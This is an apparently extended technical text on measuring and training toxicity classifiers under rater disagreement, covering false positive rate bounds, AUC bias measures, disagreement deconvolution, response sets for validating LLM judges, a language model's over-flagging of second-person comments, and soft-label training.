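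Detoxify raises a different problem for the explanation. It also flagged none of the unclear clips, but it had no access to the audio, so speech is not necessary for a 0% flag rate. Detoxify's results on this dataset are also hard to interpret because Costa-jussà and colleagues used it to choose the English and Spanish clips. They took suspected toxic clips from across its toxicity categories, and clean clips from those with every score below 0.5. Selecting clean clips this way removes some of Detoxify's potential false positives, while selecting suspected toxic clips adds harmless ones that it had wrongly identified as possibly toxic.

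MuTox's lower FPR may also come partly from flagging fewer clips. Bell and colleagues report that it had the lowest F1 of the four but markedly higher precision than MuTox-ASR, so its recall must have been lower than MuTox-ASR's. It therefore made fewer correct flags, and fewer wrong flags for each correct one, so it must have flagged fewer clips in total. That alone would explain some of its advantage in FPR, whether or not it detects tone.

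MuTox flagged none of the 48 unclear clips, and how much that means depends on its overall flag rate. If it flagged 3% of all clips and was equally likely to flag unclear ones, it would have a 23% chance of flagging none of the 48. At an overall rate of 10%, that chance would be below 1%, and the result would need an explanation other than chance.

Matching precision does not prevent this problem. Suppose a test set has 350 toxic clips and 1,600 non-toxic ones. One classifier flags 200 clips and another flags 20, and half of each one's flags are correct. Both have a precision of 50%, but the first has an FPR of 6.3% and the second 0.6%. The second has a lower FPR because it flags so few clips, and it misses 97% of the toxic ones. The matching was also done on validation data and did not fully carry over to the test clips, where MuTox and MuTox-ASR had clearly different precision.

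A fairer comparison would set each threshold so that every classifier catches the same share of the clearly toxic clips, then compare their flag rates on the unclear ones. Another option is to match overall flag rates, so that no classifier can get a low FPR by rarely flagging anything. *"You" Is Not Toxic* does this with language models that label Civil Comments, setting each model's threshold so that it flags the same share of comments as the human labels do. On a sample of 60,668 comments, each model listed flagged 7.5%, and FPRs ranged from 5.0% to 5.8%.

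Testing MuTox-ASR and MuTox at several matched thresholds would take little work, because both return a score for every clip. In the original MuTox experiments the two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, so they often rank clips similarly, and where each threshold is set could explain a good part of the difference in flags. Costa-jussà and colleagues also found that the transcript version did better than the speech version on average across 30 languages, when the training data included the languages tested. Audio could still help on clips that mention groups, but this result is a reason not to expect a general advantage from it.

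Bell and colleagues call their work more exploratory than confirmatory, and say significance tests may not be appropriate for that reason. They point out that the clips come from only two languages, both well studied, and include many fragments of sermons and Bible passages. They also warn that speech-based classifiers still have higher FPRs for some groups and should be deployed with caution. The results are a good reason to test audio access on a larger set of unclear clips, but they do not establish that it eliminates false positives.

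### Why removing middling items raises AUC

Bell and colleagues' difficulties with thresholds are a reason to prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which depends only on how often toxic items score higher than non-toxic ones. An unclear item belongs to neither class, so testers must either assign it to one or leave it out.

Leaving out items with close votes usually raises AUC. Suppose three toxic items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-toxic ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic item, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If those two items had the closest votes and the tester drops them, the AUC rises to 1, although the classifier has not changed.

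A small share of middling items can noticeably change the AUC in larger sets too. Suppose 10% of each class is middling, and a classifier orders 96% of the clear pairs correctly, 80% of the pairs with one middling item and 55% of those with two. The AUC is 0.81 × 0.96 + 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.55, or 0.93. Dropping the middling items raises it to 0.96, because the pairs that contain them account for more than half of the ordering mistakes. A tester who compares two published AUCs therefore needs to know whether both test sets kept the items on which raters were split.

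Borkan and colleagues developed versions of AUC that measure bias towards particular groups. They divide the test set into a subgroup, whose comments mention a certain identity, and the background, which is everything else. Three measures combine these parts differently:

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier cannot separate comments within the subgroup |
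| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | False positives in the subgroup |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | False negatives in the subgroup |

An early version of Perspective API shows why one AUC is not enough. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 sentences generated from templates. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", it separated toxic from non-toxic almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. A later version, which Jigsaw trained to reduce such bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

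Unclear comments in the subgroup affect these measures differently depending on their label. Suppose the subgroup has 100 clear non-toxic comments that score below a random toxic background comment 95% of the time, and 20 unclear ones that do so 70% of the time. The BPSN AUC is 0.95 without the unclear comments and 0.91 if they count as non-toxic. If they count as toxic, they affect the BNSP AUC instead, which compares them with non-toxic background comments. Suppose the subgroup also has 40 clear toxic comments that score above a random non-toxic background comment 95% of the time, and the 20 unclear ones do so 80% of the time. Including the unclear comments then lowers the BNSP AUC from 0.95 to 0.90. The same 20 comments can therefore look like a false positive or a false negative problem, depending on their label. Both choices also affect the subgroup AUC.

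Borkan and colleagues' other measure, the average equality gap, compares scores within one class. The negative version is the probability that a random non-toxic subgroup comment scores higher than a random non-toxic background comment, minus 0.5 (ignoring ties). It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is 0 if neither tends to score higher. It can detect score shifts too small to rank non-toxic comments above toxic ones. For "homosexual", the negative gap fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 between the two versions of Perspective, even though the BPSN AUC more than doubled.

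This measure is sensitive to how many unclear comments each part contains. In the earlier example, the subgroup has 20 unclear comments for every 100 clear ones, and the background has 30 for every 700. Suppose the classifier scores each kind of comment the same way in both parts, and an unclear comment outscores a clear one 80% of the time. Counting the unclear comments as non-toxic still produces a gap of about 0.04.

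The artificial sentences, which Borkan and colleagues took from earlier work, avoid such problems because they are simple and should be clearly toxic or non-toxic. On real comments, the same measures were generally lower and varied more between groups. Borkan and colleagues interpret this as more bias, but add that real comments may also be noisier. Forcing unclear comments into one of two classes could account for some of the difference, and recalculating the measures without comments that had close votes would show how much.

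### A reporting template

A tester can report all of this in a short table. The one below uses the worked example, with invented figures for how the 50 unclear items divide into two kinds and how many of the toxic items mention a group.

| | All items | Mention a group | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR on clear items | 40/800 = 5.0% | 8/100 = 8.0% | 32/700 = 4.6% |
| Recall on clear items | 120/150 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |
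| Flag rate, "cannot say" | 14/35 = 40% | 5/12 = 42% | 9/23 = 39% |
| Flag rate, "no consensus" | 11/15 = 73% | 7/8 = 88% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Bounds on the FPR | 4.8% to 7.9% | 7.4% to 17.9% | 4.5% to 6.3% |

The counts matter as much as the percentages because readers can use them to apply a different convention or calculate a confidence interval. They also show that the 88% in the table is based on eight items. Where a classifier flags no unclear items, the entry should include the upper confidence limit, for example "0 of 48, at most about 6%".

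Reporting each kind of unclear item in a separate row is useful because the remedies differ. A high flag rate on "cannot say" items may mean that the classifier reacts to words whose meaning depends on missing context. A high rate on "no consensus" items may mean that it has learned the standard of one group of raters. Some items are unclear only because the policy doesn't cover them. If the tester can label these under each plausible rule and report an FPR for each rule, they don't need a separate flag rate.

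The table should include recall because a classifier can achieve a low FPR simply by flagging very little. Below the table, the tester should state the threshold, the data used to choose it and what the threshold was meant to match.

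## Scoring a classifier against many raters

Bounds on the false positive rate (FPR) treat each unclear item as either toxic or non-toxic, even when nobody knows which. Where confident raters disagree, a tester can instead compare the classifier with the raters directly. The several ways of doing this can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

### One comment under three measures

Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic and four call it non-toxic. The simplest measure of a classifier is the chance that its label matches a randomly drawn rater's. This is 60% for "toxic" and 40% for "non-toxic", so 60% is the best possible score on this comment. A classifier that imitated the raters by answering "toxic" at random 60% of the time would score lower, matching with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

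Cross-entropy scores the probability that the classifier assigns to "toxic" rather than its final label. If that probability is q and 60% of raters called the item toxic, the cross-entropy is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). Lower is better, and the minimum is 0.67, when q is 0.6. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts this minimum, so a classifier that reproduces the vote shares exactly scores 0.

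Measuring coverage requires different data. Each rater marks every answer they consider reasonable, and these form the rater's response set. Suppose two of the four "not toxic" raters would also accept "toxic", and one of the six "toxic" raters would also accept "not toxic". Then eight of the ten accept "toxic" and five accept "not toxic". The tester picks a cut-off, and the classifier's label is covered if at least that share of raters accept it. At a cut-off of 50%, either label is covered, while at 60% only "toxic" is.

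| Probability of "toxic" | Label at 0.5 | Agreement with a random rater | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Raters who accept the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Toxic | 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.9 | Toxic | 60% | 0.98 | 0.31 | 80% |
| 0.3 | Not toxic | 40% | 0.87 | 0.19 | 50% |

The classifier that returns 0.9 agrees with more raters than the one that returns 0.3, but its KL divergence is worse. A platform that has to keep or remove the comment needs only the label, so 0.6 and 0.9 serve it equally well. A team that sorts comments by score for human moderators would want to know that 0.9 greatly overstates the agreement among raters.

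### Separating opinions from slips

Scoring a classifier by its agreement with a random rater penalises it for the raters' mistakes as well as their opinions. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) remove the mistakes by comparing the classifier with each rater's primary label, the label the rater would give most often if they judged the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers.

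The method first estimates how often raters depart from their primary label, using people who labelled the same comment more than once. The Civil Comments votes include 100,696 such repeated labels. If a rater departs with probability f, the share of repeated pairs that differ is r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Few comments have enough repeats to calculate this for each one, so Gordon and colleagues pooled comments with similar vote shares. Where 55% to 60% of raters had said "toxic", repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.176.

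The next step corrects the vote shares. If s is the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic", the expected share of toxic votes is s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Setting this to 0.6 gives s = (0.6 − f) / (1 − 2f), or about 0.65, so the 60/40 comment becomes roughly 65/35. Gordon and colleagues give 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% non-primary answers, which is almost the same ratio when the 18% are excluded. On a comment with only 10% toxic votes, an f of 0.1 or more would remove all the dissent. The method then draws a new test set from the corrected shares, with several labels per comment, and calculates the usual measures on it.

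The paper applies this to an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label, and to a neural network built for Jigsaw's competition:

| Classifier | Compared with | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | All votes, uncorrected | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Oracle | Primary labels | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | Majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
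| Neural network | Primary labels | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

A recall of 0.49 means that about half of all "toxic" opinions are about comments that most raters consider harmless. This can happen even if dissent is rare on most comments. For example, suppose most raters consider 80 of 1,000 comments toxic. If 77% of opinions on those 80 are "toxic", and only 7% of opinions on the other 920, the oracle's recall is 62 / (62 + 64), or 49%.

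The oracle's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve. Gordon and colleagues describe its scores in general this way, but a classifier could beat the oracle on the measures in the table. The neural network's recall against primary labels is 0.499, slightly above the oracle's 0.494, and a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. A classifier that ranked comments by vote share would also have a higher AUC than the oracle, which outputs only yes or no and so cannot rank a comment with 40% toxic votes above one with none. The fall in the neural network's own AUC, from 0.97 to 0.73, does not depend on whether the oracle's scores are the highest possible.

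The figures also depend on how f is estimated. A second method, for datasets without repeated labels, infers f from patterns across raters' votes and raises the oracle's AUC to 0.81 and its recall to 0.62. To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues used 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, and treated each person's most common answer as their primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on these primary labels, and 36% of the same gap for AUC.

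In the same year, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reported a simpler comparison, in which only 50% of participants agreed when Perspective API gave a comment a 90% likelihood of being toxic. This average doesn't show whether each comment divided participants evenly or whether nearly everyone agreed that half of the comments were toxic and the rest were not. The first case would need a measure that allows for disagreement, and the second would need a better classifier.

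Both results are about systems that newer ones have replaced. A later study, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), partly checks how often raters dissent. It compared one randomly drawn Civil Comments rater with the majority of the other raters. This rater flagged 6% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 10% of those with four or more second-person words. That fits the 7% in the example above, but it isn't independent confirmation because both studies use votes from the same dataset.

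Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect estimate of primary labels would not show which other answers a rater would accept. Someone who leans towards "toxic" but would also accept "not toxic" has a single primary label, so a classifier that chooses "not toxic" gets no credit.

### What a forced choice hides

Response sets record this kind of flexibility. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* as a way to test automatic raters, which are large language models (LLMs) that label items in place of people. Developers usually test an automatic rater by counting how often it gives the most common human answer. Both the people and the model typically must pick exactly one answer, a format called forced choice.

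A forced choice can produce the same votes from very different opinions. Here are two invented groups of raters who judge the same comment:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Vote "toxic" | Accept "toxic" in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident raters | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Flexible raters | 20% | 0% | 80%, who split evenly | 60% | 100% |

Nobody in the flexible group would object to "toxic", but 40% of the confident group would. More votes would not help a tester tell the groups apart, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the 60% share of toxic votes. That share is a + bc, where a is the share of raters who accept only "toxic", b is the share who accept both labels, and c is the chance that someone who accepts both picks "toxic". Even a tester who knows c has only one equation for two unknowns, a and b.

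In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, a tester can work out the response sets from single answers only if the form has a separate answer for every possible set. A yes-or-no question has two answers but three possible sets: yes, no, and both. Adding "maybe" fixes this if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Civil Comments has a "Hard to say" option but no such rule, so a rater who finds both answers reasonable might still pick "Toxic" or "Not Toxic".

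Offering raters a complete set of answers also saves money. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form with a complete set selected automatic raters about as well as three ratings per item on a form without one. Mistakes by human raters mattered less than forced choices, even when 30% of answers were wrong. Mistakes affect all models' scores similarly, so they rarely change which model ranks first. Forced choices can favour one model over another because models differ in which answer they give when both are reasonable.

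### Two automatic raters swap places

Civil Comments has only forced-choice ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues varied the share, β, of "not toxic or hard to say" raters who would also accept "toxic". If a share p of raters voted "toxic", the total share who accept it is p + β(1 − p). A comment counts as toxic if that total is at least 0.5.

The value of β can decide which automatic rater looks better. In an invented test set of 100 comments, automatic rater A flags only comments with a toxic majority, while B also flags most of the disputed ones:

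| Toxic votes | Comments | Flagged by A | Flagged by B | Count as toxic if β is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 25 | 0 | 20 | 0.29 |
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The number of comments on which each automatic rater makes the right decision is then:

| β | Comments that count as toxic | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 85 | 80 |
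| 0.3 | 50 | 60 | 95 |

A developer who compares the automatic raters with the majority vote sees only the first row, because the votes stay the same whatever β is. They would choose A, which is the wrong choice if β is 0.3.

The example uses one β for every comment, as Guerdan and colleagues do, but this is unrealistic. People who vote "not toxic" on a thank-you note would almost never accept "toxic" as well, while people who vote "not toxic" on a crude joke might. A developer with enough data should estimate β separately for comments with different vote shares.

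In the earlier version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested five models on Civil Comments. The table gives the share of decisions on which two of them matched the human raters, for different values of β:

| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Testing against the most common human answer selected Sonnet at every β. At β = 0.3, Sonnet was 34.5% worse than Mistral Small (0.55 versus 0.84).

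However, Mistral Small's results look like what a model would get by flagging everything. Such a model would be right on exactly the comments that count as toxic, so its score would rise with β as more comments crossed the cut-off. If every comment counts as toxic at β = 0.4, Sonnet's 0.42 is its flag rate. The swap in ranking is still real, but it doesn't show that Mistral Small is better at recognising toxicity. Developers should check the flag rate before acting on a ranking like this.

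The direction of KL divergence can also change which model is selected, because measuring from the model's answers to the human ones usually gives a different result from measuring the other way. At β = 0, one direction selected Sonnet and the other selected Mistral Small, which matched the human decisions only 6% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and gives the same result in both directions. If raters split 60/40 and a model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.06.

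### How high β might be

Guerdan and colleagues asked the models for both kinds of answer to judge which values of β are plausible. The implied β was 0.32 for Sonnet 3.5 and 0.44 for Mistral Small, but between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other three models. They consider values of at least 0.3 plausible because Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small agreed best with the human ratings. This is weak evidence, since how readily a model accepts two answers is a poor guide to how readily people do, and Mistral Small agreed well only if β was already high.

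It would be better to ask people to answer the forced choice and then mark every answer they would accept. According to the documentation for the study's code, which Guerdan published as lguerdan under the same title, about 100 ratings of both kinds are enough to reconstruct response sets reasonably well. If 20 of 100 people who answered "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", the estimate of β is 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.29. In the invented example, A would be the better choice across most of this interval, but B would be better near the upper end. Developers can report this range or collect more ratings.

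The documentation suggests that on yes-or-no questions, marking every reasonable answer may be easier than having to pick one, because raters don't have to agonise over the choice. It might take longer when there are many possible answers. A developer who can't collect new ratings can repeat the comparison with several values of β and see whether the ranking changes.

The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the usual method chose an automatic rater that performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. In one example from the documentation, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, came fourth under the usual method. These results are good evidence that forced choices can mislead developers, but developers can't infer the loss on a typical task from the worst case. Where nearly all raters accept only one answer, both methods should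 choose the same model.

### A language model that flags 22% of comments

*"You" Is Not Toxic* tested automatic raters on a much larger scale. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 1.25 million comments using the same four-option question as the Civil Comments raters. It flagged 22.3% of the comments, while the crowd flagged 7.6%. Measured against the crowd's labels, Haiku's false positive rate was 18.8%, and its agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.25.

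For every 1,000 comments, these rates work out as follows:

| Crowd label | Flagged by Haiku | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (76) | 49 | 27 |
| Non-toxic (924) | 174 | 750 |

78% of Haiku's flags are wrong by the crowd's standard. Haiku flags about three times as many comments as the crowd does, so its threshold is part of the problem. When flag rates were matched to the crowd's, the study's false positive rates were only 5% to 6%.

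The word "you" also makes Haiku more likely to call a comment toxic. It called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. The single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study flagged such comments too often.

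A classifier's bias can create false trends in research that uses its labels. Deeper replies in a conversation contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels suggest that toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The crowd's labels show a slight decline of 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the false increase. Showing Haiku the comment each reply answers made the increase larger, so missing context does not explain it.

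An overall agreement figure can miss this kind of error. When both models flagged as many comments as the crowd on a 5% sample of the data, a version of Haiku that rates comments from 0 to 100 had a kappa of 0.31, and Google's Gemma had 0.26. Yet Gemma correctly showed toxicity falling with depth, while Haiku showed it rising. The study proves that even a model with a kappa of 0.9 could show a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

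### How many false positives could be "hard to say"?

Because Civil Comments merges "hard to say" with "not toxic", some of Haiku's false positives may be comments that raters were unsure about. We can roughly estimate how many.

The single human rater flagged 6% to 10% of non-toxic comments, depending on how often the word "you" appears in them. If the average is 8% and every comment has four raters, as 66% do, about a third of the non-toxic comments (roughly 300 of the 924) have one toxic vote out of four. Whether such a comment changes class depends on how many of its other three raters were unsure and how the tester counts unsure votes.

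If unsure votes are left out of the total, the comment becomes toxic when at least two of the three were unsure. If unsure votes count as toxic, one is enough. The table shows the FPR after removing these comments from the non-toxic class, assuming that Haiku flagged every one of them:

| Unsure share of the other votes | FPR, unsure votes left out | FPR, unsure votes counted as toxic |
|---|---|---|
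| 5% | 18.7% (2 comments removed) | 14.9% (43 removed) |
| 20% | 16.0% (31 removed) | 3.6% (146 removed) |

In CREHate, 2.7% to 6.8% of individual answers were "I don't know", depending on the country. The rate would probably be higher on disputed comments, so 20% is possible here. But the 3.6% figure also depends on every unsure rater leaning towards "toxic" and on Haiku having flagged all 146 comments. Leaving out the unsure votes is more neutral and lowers the FPR by less than three points. The calculation ignores comments with no toxic votes, which would become toxic only if unsure votes counted as toxic.

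The results for "you" also suggest that uncertainty among raters is not the main cause. If Haiku had flagged all non-toxic comments at the same 12% rate as those without "you", its FPR would be almost seven points lower. Some comments that address another person are more hostile, and the single human rater's rate also rises for comments with "you", but only by four points, compared with 39 for Haiku.

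Another possibility is that people and Haiku resolve the same doubt differently. A person who finds both answers reasonable may default to "not toxic", and Haiku to "toxic". β is meant to measure this difference. With four raters, a comment with one toxic vote counts as toxic once β reaches one third, because 0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5. About 300 more comments per 1,000 would then count as toxic, and Haiku's main fault might be flagging too few.

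New labels could settle the question at modest cost. Haiku has about 217,000 false positives in this dataset. Researchers could draw 400 of them at random and have new raters label them, with "hard to say" kept separate. That would be enough to estimate the share that people are unsure about to within five percentage points. Asking the same raters for response sets would also give an estimate of β.

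### Automatic annotation and human checks

Bell and colleagues advise against fully automatic annotation of toxicity. Their raters refined the guidelines and went back to disputed audio. An automatic rater that returns one label per clip does neither unless someone builds a procedure for it.

The main argument for automatic annotation is scale, since having four people label each of 1.25 million comments means paying for five million labels. A model can also be more consistent than a person. When the researchers had Haiku label the 5% sample a second time, it changed its decision on 2.4% of comments. Human raters changed theirs 29.1% of the time in Gordon and colleagues' study, but that figure covers comments on which raters were evenly divided, and most comments in the Haiku sample were presumably easier.

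Some automatic raters are less stable. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that language models scoring the quality of generated text often disagree with their own earlier scores, and in the worst case their ratings are almost arbitrary. Developers should therefore run each item at least twice before relying on a new model. Even consistent labels can be wrong. Haiku repeats its mistake about "you" on every run, so averaging several runs won't remove it. Adding other language models may not either, since they share the bias.

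Combining automatic and human labels avoids much of this problem. In the simplest version, people label a random sample, and the researcher corrects the model's total by the difference between the two sets of labels. If Haiku flags 223 comments in a sample of 1,000 and people call 76 toxic, the correction is 14.7 percentage points, and the estimate for the whole dataset falls from 22.3% to 7.6%.

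With a model this inaccurate, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the model, because its standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Better methods give automatic labels less weight when they predict human labels poorly. *"You" Is Not Toxic* introduces such a method, Threadsafe, which also uses the model's scores to decide which comments people should label. In simulated audits, its confidence intervals were reliable with 250 or more human labels, and 1,000 were enough to rule out Haiku's false increase in toxicity.

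This makes a strong case for using automatic raters to estimate totals and trends. The case is weaker for labelling individual comments, because a corrected average doesn't show which of Haiku's flags are wrong. The corrected estimate also uses the human labels' definition of toxicity. If those labels count "hard to say" as non-toxic, the estimate does too, so even a mostly automatic project needs a sample in which people can say they are unsure.

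## Training on unclear items

During training, a program scores each example, calculates a loss (a number that grows as the score moves away from a target) and adjusts the classifier to reduce it. Unclear comments have no obvious target, so a developer who can measure the classifier's errors on them still has to decide what it should learn from them.

Suppose ten raters choose between "not toxic", "hard to say" and "toxic". Six answer "not toxic", four "toxic" and nobody "hard to say". A majority label would make the target "not toxic", exactly as if all ten had agreed. The alternatives are:

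| Treatment | What the classifier learns from this comment |
|---|---|
| Dropping it | Nothing |
| A soft label | That the score should be 0.4 |
| One output per rater | That four particular people say "toxic" and six say "not toxic" |
| An extra class | That the comment is "polarised" |

### Dropping them

The usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier is cross-entropy. If q is the classifier's probability of "toxic", the loss is −ln q for an item labelled toxic and −ln(1 − q) for one labelled non-toxic. Dropping an item from training is the same as multiplying its loss by 0.

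Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021, *Agreeing to Disagree*) tested how much a classifier loses or gains from training on unclear items. Five American crowd workers labelled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 elections and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. One tweet in every batch of five had a known answer, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of these right, so careless raters probably caused few of the remaining disagreements.

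They then trained BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on sets of 900 tweets with different levels of agreement. Half the tweets in each set were offensive. The last column gives results for a BERT model first trained on a large general dataset of abusive tweets.

| Votes on the training tweets | Tweets | F1 | F1 with general training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
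| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | 0.753 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.730 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.752 |

Dropping the tweets on which annotators split 3–2 from the full set raised F1 by one point, or by 0.4 points when the model had general training first. The gain is small, but it came with a third less data, so a developer who only wants to predict majority labels can drop these tweets without hurting performance.

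Labels decided by a 3–2 vote still carried some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced them with random labels, F1 for the classifier trained only on those tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505. This is a good argument against settling close votes at random, which some earlier researchers had suggested.

Dropping split items from the test set is a different matter, because it hides the classifier's worst results:

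| Votes on the training tweets | F1 on 5–0 tweets | F1 on 4–1 tweets | F1 on 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 and 4–1 (1,800 tweets) | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 5–0 (900 tweets) | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 (900 tweets) | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that training on high-agreement tweets always works better, even when testing on tweets that split annotators. A classifier trained on high-agreement tweets did get the best score on split tweets, but it had twice as much training data. When both training sets had 900 tweets, the classifier trained on split tweets scored slightly higher on split tweets (0.567 against 0.552).

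The low F1 of 0.574 is close to the best any classifier could achieve against these labels. Suppose 60% of the public would call a tweet offensive, and five raters split three to two. The chance that the majority chose "offensive" is 0.6³ × 0.4² / (0.6³ × 0.4² + 0.6² × 0.4³), which simplifies to 60%. A classifier that always predicted the public's majority view would therefore disagree with the raters' majority label on 40% of such tweets.

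Systems built by other teams also do worse on tweets that raters disagree about. Leonardelli and colleagues had five raters relabel 1,173 tweets from the test set of OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language. The raters were unanimous on 76% of the tweets and split three to two on only 10%. Across 81 competition entries, the average F1 was 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on the split ones. Scores in the competition were therefore high in large part because the test set contained few disputed tweets.

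Some dataset builders drop only some of the disputed comments. Pachinger and colleagues removed comments that two raters had called toxic and two or three had not, but kept those with three toxic votes against two and labelled them toxic. This raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.57 to 0.64, as one would expect after removing disputed items. It also skews the labels of divisive comments towards "toxic". If exactly half of the public would call a comment toxic, five raters produce at least three toxic votes 50% of the time, exactly two 31% of the time, and at most one 19% of the time. The rule drops the comments with exactly two toxic votes, so 73% of those that stay are labelled toxic, and a classifier trained on them will tend to flag comments that divide people evenly. Pachinger and colleagues wanted this because they aimed to miss fewer comments that a minority finds toxic. The rule is a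 poor fit for a developer who worries more about false positives.

Dropping unclear items removes both the "cannot say" and the "no consensus" examples, so a classifier cannot learn to tell them apart. It will still score such items in use, but its training has not determined what those scores should be.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the item and uses the share of toxic votes as the target. For a share of 0.4, the cross-entropy loss is

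L = −0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q).

Its slope is

dL/dq = −0.4/q + 0.6/(1 − q) = (q − 0.4) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when q is below 0.4 and positive when it is above. Training moves the score against the slope, so the score moves towards 0.4 from either side. With the label "not toxic", the slope would be 1/(1 − q), which is always positive, so training would push the score towards 0.

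Training on every vote separately has almost the same effect. Four toxic and six non-toxic votes give a total loss of −4 ln q − 6 ln(1 − q), which is ten times the loss above and has its minimum at the same point. The only difference is that comments with more raters get more weight.

Majority labels also produce intermediate scores, but distorted ones. If 40% of the public would call each of many similar comments toxic, and five people rate each comment, about 32% of the comments get a toxic majority, so training pulls the model's scores for these comments towards 0.32. If 20% of the public would call them toxic, training pulls the scores towards 0.06. Soft labels pull the scores towards 0.4 and 0.2, because the average share of toxic votes matches public opinion whatever the number of raters.

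The Polish classifiers in *Bielik Guard* use soft labels in a working system. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts in five categories, such as hate or self-harm. They gave over 60,000 ratings, with an average of seven or eight people rating each text.

The developers also tried the mean squared error, (q − t)² for a target t, and found that cross-entropy worked better, probably because squared error corrects confident mistakes slowly. A classifier computes q from an unbounded number z, and the loss's slope with respect to z is q − t for cross-entropy but 2(q − t)q(1 − q) for squared error. When q is 0.99 and t is 0.4, the slope for cross-entropy is about 50 times steeper. Both losses used soft labels, so this comparison does not show that soft labels are better than majority labels.

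The *Bielik Guard* results also show that mismatched thresholds can cause errors after training. The test labels require 60% agreement among raters, but the classifiers flag a text at a predicted share of 0.5, so correct scores between 0.5 and 0.6 can count as false positives. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier flags 100 texts, each of which 55% of the public would call hateful. With seven raters, 60% agreement takes five votes. Only about 32 of the texts would get that many, and the other 68 would count as false positives.

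This mismatch raises recall and lowers precision. The larger classifier had a recall of 0.835 and an F1 of 0.791 across all categories, which implies a precision of about 0.75. Other errors could cause the same imbalance, but rescoring the predictions with a cut-off of 0.6 would show how much comes from the mismatch.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the training method. The developers describe version 1.1 as identical to version 1.0 except for a corrected threshold for crime. The correction reduced the smaller classifier's false positive rate on real user prompts from 1.20% to 0.63%, but its recall on a separate set of harmful prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%.

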